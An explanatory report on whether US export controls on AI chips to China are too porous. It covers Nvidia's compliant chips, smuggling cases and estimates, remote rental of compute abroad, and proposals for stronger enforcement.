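# Are US chip export controls on China too porous to slow frontier AI?

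## How the controls work and how Nvidia's China chips fitted under them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, does this mainly by requiring licences, so a sale is illegal unless BIS approves it first. For most of that time BIS has told applicants to expect a refusal. The controls apply mainly to data center processors, especially those that the American company Nvidia designs and has made in Taiwan. These processors supply compute, the computing power that developers use for training, which builds an AI model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers.

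The stated reasons for the controls are military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) wrote in the preamble to its October 2023 rule that China wanted advanced chips for AI models that would help it surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. BIS was most concerned about frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, and their use in weapons design, military planning and cyberattacks.

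From 2023 on, critics argued that the controls were too porous to slow China's frontier AI. Frontier AI needs large amounts of compute, which the controls are meant to deny China, but they said China was still getting it in three ways. Nvidia has sold it compliant chips, which fall just under the control limits and so need no licence. Smugglers have supplied restricted chips by diversion, sending chips sold for one destination to another where they are prohibited. Chinese firms have also bought remote access, which lets them use chips in a data center elsewhere over a network without owning or importing them.

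The effect of leaks depends on their size. The controls still mostly work if leaks supply a tenth of what Chinese developers want, but not if they supply nine tenths. Some critics also question how much a limit on hardware slows AI development, even without leaks. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argued that better software lets Chinese laboratories train strong models on weaker chips, so the limit restrains them less each year.

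"Slow" is just as vague. It could mean that the controls stop China from building frontier models at all, delay it by months or years, or make the same result more expensive. If a Chinese model matches an American one eight months later, the controls have not stopped China, but they may still have delayed it. Whether the controls have succeeded depends on which of these effects their defenders are promising, and officials have seldom said.

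### The October 2022 test and the chips that passed it

The first rule restricted a chip only if its processing speed scored at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The speed score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed, which offsets the higher speeds that chips reach on shorter numbers. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and its link ran at exactly 600 GB/s. The newer H100 easily exceeded both thresholds, with a score of about 15,800 and a link of 900 GB/s.

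The rule covered the link between chips because developers of large models split training across thousands of chips, which must exchange results at every step before they can continue. Slow links leave fast processors idle. But the rule restricted only chips that met both the speed and link conditions, so a chip that failed either one could still be exported. Nvidia cut the link to 400 GB/s, left the speed score unchanged, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and the H800. The H800 had the same speed score as the H100.

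The slower link was a modest handicap. Engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data, or exchange it while still calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek did both when it trained on H800s. Within a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that chips not covered by the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### The October 2023 rule

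BIS then replaced the link test with two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is the old speed score with a clearer calculation method. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added density to stop buyers from getting around the controls by ordering a larger number of small chips that together equal the forbidden large ones.

Under the new rule, a data center chip falls in the top tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could ship lower-tier chips to China without a licence if they notified BIS beforehand and it raised no objection within 25 days. The rule exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they are not designed or marketed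 for data centers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, is above that limit with a TPP of 5,285, and Gupta and colleagues note that Nvidia soon began selling a slower version, the RTX 4090D, in China.

BIS had read reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad, so the rule also extended the licence requirement to any firm headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, wherever the firm operates. BIS also began requiring licences for exports to dozens of other countries, mostly with a presumption of approval, because it feared that chips would pass through them on the way to China.

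Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, giving it a TPP of 2,368. That is 1.3% below 2,400, where the lower tier starts. Because its TPP is above 1,600, the chip also had to meet a density limit of 3.2. Its processor measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. The figures below follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

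| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The last two columns show what BIS left unrestricted. After BIS dropped the link test, Nvidia gave the H20 the full link speed of 900 GB/s. The rule had never limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside an AI chip, and reads it about a fifth faster than the H100 reads its own.

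### Weak for training, strong for inference

Training is mostly arithmetic, so its speed depends mainly on the chips' TPP. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations, large for 2024, in about 29 days, while 10,000 H20s would need about 196. A buyer could match the H100s' time with 67,000 H20s, but would have to pay for, house, power and synchronize them all.

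Inference, unlike training, is often limited by how fast a chip can read its memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If the parameters fill 70 gigabytes and the chip serves one user, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so the H20 generates text faster despite having 15% of the H100's processing speed. The advantage is smaller in a commercial service, where one reading of the parameters serves many users at once and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. Processing a long prompt also takes a lot of arithmetic. Still, the H20 was a first-rate chip for much of the work of running a model, and the rule allowed its export because BIS had set the limits with training in mind.

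The H20 can also train models. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, released a model called Hunyuan-Large in November 2024 along with its training code, and Gupta and colleagues examined the code to work out which chips had run it. The scripts call a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips, use a 16-bit number format that Nvidia has supported only since the A100's generation, and switch on a direct memory link between chips that Nvidia reserves for its data center products. That leaves a short list that includes the A100, the H100 and the H20. The code doesn't show which of the listed chips Tencent used, but Tencent's own description of the project names the H20.

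According to the study, Tencent saved arithmetic by making Hunyuan-Large a mixture-of-experts model, in which only 52 billion of the parameters process any one token. Tencent also used software that spreads the model and its intermediate results across many chips, which the H20's large memory and fast link make easier.

The study is less reliable on how much performance Tencent gave up. It puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but the TPP figures put it at 15%. It also doesn't say how many H20s Tencent used or for how long. Tencent reported training on about 7 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token). Ten thousand H20s could do that in about six weeks, and the same number of H100s in about one. The models that Hunyuan-Large matched were open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1, so the result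 shows that a company with enough H20s could train a good model in 2024. It tells us much less about the largest training runs, where a sevenfold speed disadvantage is hardest to overcome by buying more chips.

### Closed and reopened, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, BIS imposed a licence requirement on HBM to keep it from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which needed it for their own AI processors. The rule did not cover memory already mounted on a chip that passed the 2023 test, so Chinese firms could still buy HBM as part of an H20.

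In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence, citing the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use. Smuggling continued after legal sales stopped. In July the administration changed its mind and promised licences, and in August President Trump said that the government would take 15% of the revenue.

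By then Beijing had become less receptive to the H20. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials pressed companies not to buy it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

That December Trump went further and said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the top-tier limit set in 2023, so it was never a compliant chip.

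The legal form followed in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Memory bandwidth, the gap that had made the H20 attractive, thus became part of the test. Applicants have to meet several conditions:

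- The exports must not delay any order from an American customer, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users.
- Total exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States, measured in TPP.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment on US soil.
- The buyer must have procedures to keep military users out, including users who connect remotely, and the applicant must list any remote customers from China and seven other places.

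The cap rules out chips made only for China, like the A800, because it limits a chip's sales there to half its American sales, and such a chip would have none. The testing condition explains the chips' indirect route to China. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan have to enter the country first, and the government collects its 25% as a tariff when they arrive.

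### How many chips arrived

No public source gives a count of H20s, but a fair guess is that Nvidia delivered somewhat more than 1.3 million, nearly all before the licence requirement. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in mid-2024 that Nvidia would deliver more than a million that year, at $12,000 to $13,000 each. Nvidia later reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that included the April 2025 letter, or about 350,000 more chips at those prices.

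How useful the H20 is depends on the task. Analysts often convert mixed chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. By that measure, a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s, but by memory bandwidth they equal nearly 1.2 million. Two people may therefore agree on the facts even if one cites the first number to show that the leak was small and the other cites the second to show that it was enormous.

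H200s arrived late and in small numbers. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers. By August Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had each received about 10,000 H200s (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). By November several large internet companies had about that many.

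The restriction now came from China. Each buyer's American licence covers up to 100,000 chips, but China also issues import licences case by case, and most of each allowance has to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong. The city is a natural place to hold them because American export rules treat it as part of China and Beijing's import rules evidently do not.

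The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That would be $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips. Nvidia may not have booked many of the sales yet, or the two sources may have been wrong. The evidence for the mainland supports a figure in the tens of thousands. If the stock in Hong Kong is real and Beijing lets it in, it would give China about four times the computing speed of a million H20s.

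Nvidia said in November that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had included none in its forecast, but did not explain why. The Chinese sales were about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia took in from data center products in the same quarter, so it can afford to go without them for now.

### Whether to sell

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued through 2025 against selling China the H20 or anything better. It argued that the H20 would help China develop frontier models, whatever the chip's TPP, because it excels at inference. Newer models reason at length before they answer, and developers improve them by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the good attempts, so much of training now consists of inference. IFP added that Chinese factories could not make enough AI chips to meet demand, so imported chips would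 add to China's total instead of displacing domestic ones. Every chip made for China also uses memory and factory capacity that could have served an American buyer. All these arguments applied more strongly to the H200, because it is also good at ordinary training and Huawei had no chip to match it.

Nvidia and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, took the other side. ITIF argued mainly that American chipmakers fund their research from sales and that China is too large a market to give up. Nvidia has put more emphasis on the argument that developers who build on its chips and software find it hard to switch, so sales keep China's AI industry dependent on American technology, whereas a ban leaves the market to Huawei. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, was still making this case in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang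 Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In the same article, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them.

The two sides disagree most about what a Chinese company does when it cannot buy from Nvidia. If it buys from Huawei instead, a ban loses America a customer and gains it little. If Huawei has no chips to spare, the company goes without, and the ban works. IFP's argument is stronger in the short run, since Chinese internet companies queued for H200s while Huawei was already selling all it could make. The dependence argument has weakened since Beijing began to hold back imports. A government that leaves its own companies short of compute to avoid relying on Nvidia will not come to rely on it just because Washington permits the sale. ITIF's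 point about revenue still holds, but the revenue is small for now, at 2% of Nvidia's data center sales.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill from Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would give Congress time to review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The committee approved the bill by a wide margin in January 2026, days after the H200 rule came out.

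Nvidia broke no law by selling the A800, H800 and H20. The fault was in the limits. BIS restricted the speed of the link between chips in 2022 and processing speed in 2023, but each time the chips' value lay in other features. BIS ended H800 sales with a new rule and H20 sales with a letter, and the White House twice allowed chip sales to China again within a year. The number of chips sold this way therefore reflects what Washington chose to allow and, since the summer of 2025, also what Beijing chose to accept.

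## Smuggled chips

Smugglers have dealt mostly in chips that were barred from export to China at the time: the H100, the H200 and, since 2025, the B200. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation and computes more than twice as fast as the H100. All three are far better for training than the H20, so even a modest number of them matters.

The usual route has three steps. A company in a third country, most often in Southeast Asia, buys servers and names itself as the user, so the sale needs no licence. The company or a broker then sends the servers on to China, which breaks American law. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power, reports that dealers in China then sell them to the final users, which is not a crime there. Most public evidence therefore comes from American prosecutors, who see the first two steps,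 and from journalists who have talked to the dealers.

### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers from a Californian manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office named Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pose as the servers' user. The conspirators allegedly showed the manufacturer's auditors thousands of non-working replicas, and later set up some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection.

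The $2.5 billion is the value of what the intermediary bought. Prosecutors allege that most of it reached China, but the only amount they specify is at least $510 million, sent in a few weeks of April and May 2025. At the average price in Epoch AI's data, that is about 16,000 chips.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea establishes that Sun took part in a conspiracy, but not the $2.5 billion figure or anyone else's guilt. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant.

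### Megaspeed and what Nvidia knew

Much less is settled about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how it started, drawing on *New York Times* reporting. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after BIS tightened the rules on sales to Chinese-headquartered firms abroad and four days after a new Singaporean entity took ownership of it. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed up Alibaba, one of China's largest internet companies, as its main customer and raised billions of dollars to buy chips.

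By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. The smuggling allegation is based on the other 50,000 or so. Some or all of them may have gone to China, but nobody has shown publicly where they are.

The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published an official timeline of the Megaspeed case in November 2026. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department has since taken over a criminal investigation. The timeline mentions no charges against Megaspeed.

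Nvidia's knowledge matters legally because an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules willfully. Nvidia's critics point out that it kept defending Megaspeed in public after blocking it, and gave the Commerce Department an incomplete account of its sales, according to CFR's *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress’s Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026). Nvidia replies that it blocked the company voluntarily. BIS never sent it an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that sales to a particular customer need a licence. If BIS suspected Megaspeed from 2024 and did not tell Nvidia, the government shares the blame.

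Jensen Huang answered questions from House members behind closed doors on 1 December 2026. In a prepared statement, he said that to his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips, and that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that by the end of the interview Huang had accepted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) also reported the Republicans' summary, which said Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or how it had vetted the company.

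Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but said the chips were diverted after Nvidia had sold them to server makers. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang had earlier denied that smuggling happens, and although he now admitted it, the hearings produced no figure for its size.

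### Estimating the total

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first public estimates of AI chip smuggling into China in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their best guess was that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would enter China that year. They expected thousands to tens of thousands a year if Chinese buyers made a concerted effort. They suggested that the United States could tolerate tens or hundreds of smuggled chips a year, well below what one frontier laboratory needs.

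By 2025, Grunewald and Fist had more evidence. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, and the pair had found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites, though some were probably fake. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) models smuggling from such reports, using inputs such as the number of sellers and how much each sold. Its median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist had given even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips that year. The 2025 model also estimated that smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training compute China gained in 2024, with a plausible range of 1% to 40%.

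Epoch AI estimates the total smuggled through the end of 2025 in two ways. The first starts from public allegations of diversion in 2024 and 2025, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of that computing power. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. It counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case, for example, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling and arrives at a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

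Epoch AI's estimate depends most on its assumption about how much diversion has been discovered, which it puts at about 25%, with a plausible range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end). Its median estimate of 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents implies that known cases contribute about 130,000 after the reductions. The total would be 1.3 million if those were only 10% of smuggled chips, and about 165,000 if they were 80%. Changing this assumption can therefore change the estimate eightfold, which is nearly the full width of the method's 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

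The 25% figure is a guess based on estimates that authorities detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud, but chip smuggling may not resemble either. New cases keep appearing. In October 2026, prosecutors charged a Californian businessman with smuggling more than $300 million of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Epoch AI's list, compiled in April, seems to have no matching case.

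The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's resale market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI follows CNAS in using ranges of 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the trade and that users import the rest themselves, which raises the figure to about 145,000. For 2025, it allows for much larger dealers during the H20 ban because the *Financial Times* reported that one sold nearly $400 million of chips in that period. For the two years combined, the method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

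Epoch AI combines the two results into its main estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is narrower than either method's own, partly because averaging two uncertain numbers cancels some of the error. Errors cancel less when they are related, and both methods rely on some of the same news reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

The agreement between the Epoch AI and CNAS estimates is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS. A third estimate, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents but started from the CNAS figure for 2024.

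The growth in smuggling is clearer than its scale. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by only two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to faster chips.

### A large share of a small total

Public allegations of smuggling cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, that is about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world stock of about 22 million. The percentages below are based on these figures.

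| | Low estimate | Median | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled compute (H100-equivalents) | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| Compared with China's legal and domestic supply | 24% | 55% | 133% |
| Share of China's total compute | 19% | 35% | 57% |
| China's total as a share of world compute | 7% | 8% | 13% |

Smuggling made a big difference to Chinese developers but left most of the American lead in compute intact. In the median estimate, it added about half to the compute China had from other sources. The smuggled chips had three times the computing speed of all the H20s China had imported, which Epoch AI counts as 220,000 H100-equivalents. Even with the smuggled chips, China had less than a tenth of the world's compute. Smuggling supplied about as much compute as one American company, Elon Musk's xAI, had at the time.

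### What smuggling costs the buyer

Defenders of the controls argue that smuggling is expensive, so the controls slow China even when chips get through. CNAS argued in 2023 that even if smuggling continued on a large scale, efforts to curb it would force China to spend more to keep up.

The evidence on smuggled chips' prices is mixed. Epoch AI says resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what manufacturers charge. In one of its cases, chips worth about $50 million resold for $103 million, but in another the markup was only 28%. Grunewald and Fist concluded from press reports that smuggled chips were "not substantially more expensive" than legal ones in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks rather than months for them. They also cite a *Financial Times* report from September 2024 that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in America.

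Even a doubled price would not have put off many buyers. A smuggled H100 would have cost them $37,500 to $50,000, compared with $25,000 elsewhere. Matching its processing speed with legal chips would have taken nearly seven H20s, at a total of more than $80,000, so the smuggled chip was cheaper for training. A company with a fixed budget still gets a third to a half fewer chips because of the markup, but large Chinese internet companies can afford to pay more.

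Small lots could be a greater obstacle, because frontier training needs thousands of chips in one place. Many of the dealers that journalists interviewed in 2024 sold dozens at a time, and one described typical orders of 200 or 300. The two big cases suggest that smugglers can also move chips in bulk. If the Supermicro allegations are true, 16,000 chips went to China within weeks, enough for a large training cluster if one customer got them all. But large schemes may be easier to detect, so the known cases may overstate their share of the trade. Some reports name DeepSeek as a final buyer, but public evidence rarely identifies the buyers, so outsiders can't tell how widely the chips are scattered.

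Nvidia says it services only authorized products, so smuggled chips also come without its normal support. CNAS put the failure rate of A100s in data centers at roughly 5% a year, which would mean 500 failures a year in a cluster of 10,000. These failures add inconvenience and expense, but buyers can keep spares, and in 2025 Reuters found repair shops in Shenzhen working on banned Nvidia chips. Price and poor support seem to be minor obstacles compared with the limited number of chips smugglers can obtain.

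### Better enforcement

The most careful evidence that the controls leak comes from people who want stronger enforcement. Grunewald and Fist concluded that smuggling "significantly undermines" the controls and recommended more money for BIS and closer tracking of chips. Anyone who uses their numbers to argue for repeal also has to show that better enforcement would fail or cost too much. Wanting stronger enforcement gives Grunewald and Fist a reason to see a large problem, just as Nvidia's sales gave it a reason to see none. The prosecutions and Huang's admission have since added evidence for their view over Nvidia's.

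BIS has had few people to enforce export controls. Its budget for enforcing all of them was $55 million in 2024, less than half of what smugglers probably earned from three reported cases, according to Grunewald and Fist. One officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and in May 2024 BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its staff. The White House asked Congress to raise the agency's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026. Prosecutors have since become more active, and the Department of Justice says seventeen people have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

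CNAS proposed in 2023 that BIS keep a register of exported chips and inspect a random sample. If 10,000 out of a million chips are missing, each check has a 1% chance of finding one, so 229 checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one (0.99²²⁹ is about 0.1). Repeating this every six months would take about 460 checks a year and cost about $11 million. If 3% of chips were missing, 76 checks would give the same chance. Owners would mail the selected chips to a US office, so they could not fool inspectors with a warehouse of replicas. Sampling can reveal smuggling, but BIS would still need investigators to find out who is responsible.

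Location verification checks remotely where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have location verification and exporters to report suspected diversion to BIS.

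Nvidia adopted part of this idea on 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's House interview. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of chips for BIS audits. A new chief compliance officer will report to Huang and the board, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

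Nvidia's tracking requirement is aimed at companies like Megaspeed, but its reach is limited. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Megaspeed alone had imported more than that. Huang told senators that some customers and countries may refuse the tracking. Nvidia also sells most of its chips to server makers, so it often doesn't know who ends up with them.

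Chinese-owned firms can also buy chips inside the United States. BIS requires a licence to sell to them abroad but not domestically, because a domestic sale is not an export. McGuire cites Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US government's list of restricted companies. Aivres had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers and may have kept supplying it after Nvidia stopped. Since November 2026, BIS has required licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, so Aivres would now need approval to ship them there. But it can still buy chips in America without a licence, so BIS cannot stop the chips until they are leaving the country.

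## Renting restricted chips in other countries

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally train models on chips they could not legally buy. The export rules covered the movement of chips. If a Malaysian company bought H100s, installed them in Malaysia and rented them over a network to a customer in Shanghai, no chips were exported to China. BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

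Companies headquartered in China needed a licence to buy restricted chips, even for a data center abroad, but they could generally rent the same chips from another owner without one. In May 2025, BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial models.

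Chinese companies could even rent chips inside the United States, because a sale to an American data center is not an export. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) suspects that some do, but that most prefer other countries, where the US government has less power to monitor them.

Estimates of smuggling don't include rented compute. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, for example, counts only chips that went to China in breach of the rules, whereas rented chips stay where the seller said they would be.

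### Who rented, and how much

Most of the known rentals are in Southeast Asia. Tan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train financial and scientific models. The next month, Tencent reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract to use 15,000 B200s at a Japanese cloud company.

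ByteDance's deal is larger. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites reports that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of all the hardware Aolani had before. The committee also cites a report that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia, but does not say how many chips were involved. The press reports about Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rely largely on unnamed sources.

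A B200 computes about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the three deals with known numbers come to roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents. ByteDance's chips in Malaysia make up about 80,000 of these, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in under four days. The same run would take 10,000 H100s about a month.

China could be renting much more compute than the known deals cover. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of US cloud compute would add more than 60% to China's AI compute. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, links that percentage to 670,000 H100-equivalents in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. That is roughly Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, but it is less reliable because it depends on an assumed market share. The known deals account for less than a fifth of the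 670,000, though some deals may be missing from that count. For example, SemiAnalysis has reported that ByteDance is the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle.

The 60% also depends on how much compute China already has, and implies a starting total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, which may include some rented chips. Against that total, 670,000 would be about 24%. Rental is probably a large leak on either figure, but nobody outside the companies knows how many chips are rented.

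### The chips behind Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, turned rental into a political problem. Within days Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking the export rules. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, among Nvidia's newest Blackwell products, and also "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed with Kratsios.

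The two parts of the accusation differ legally. Moonshot needed a licence to acquire the servers, wherever it put them, but using GB300s in Thailand was probably legal at the time if a company from outside China owned them and had bought them honestly. Kratsios's "likely" leaves open whether the Thai chips trained K3, and he did not say in his statement how many there were.

In August, BIS began to review how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The review suggests that, almost four years after the first controls, the US government didn't know how much they were renting.

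A later report, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), described documents obtained by Bloomberg in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 B300 servers in China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, far too few to explain a model like K3. The deal would also involve smuggled chips, since nobody could legally have sent B300s to China.

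### The case for leaving rental open

The rental problem was clear early on. In *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations*, Welch and Schneider (2023) asked Lennart Heim, a researcher who has defended the controls, and the historian Chris Miller how export controls on cloud computing might work. But not all supporters of strict chip controls wanted to stop rentals. For the US government, renting has an advantage over smuggling because the hardware stays outside China. A cloud provider can lock out a customer the same day, while a smuggled chip can run for years out of reach.

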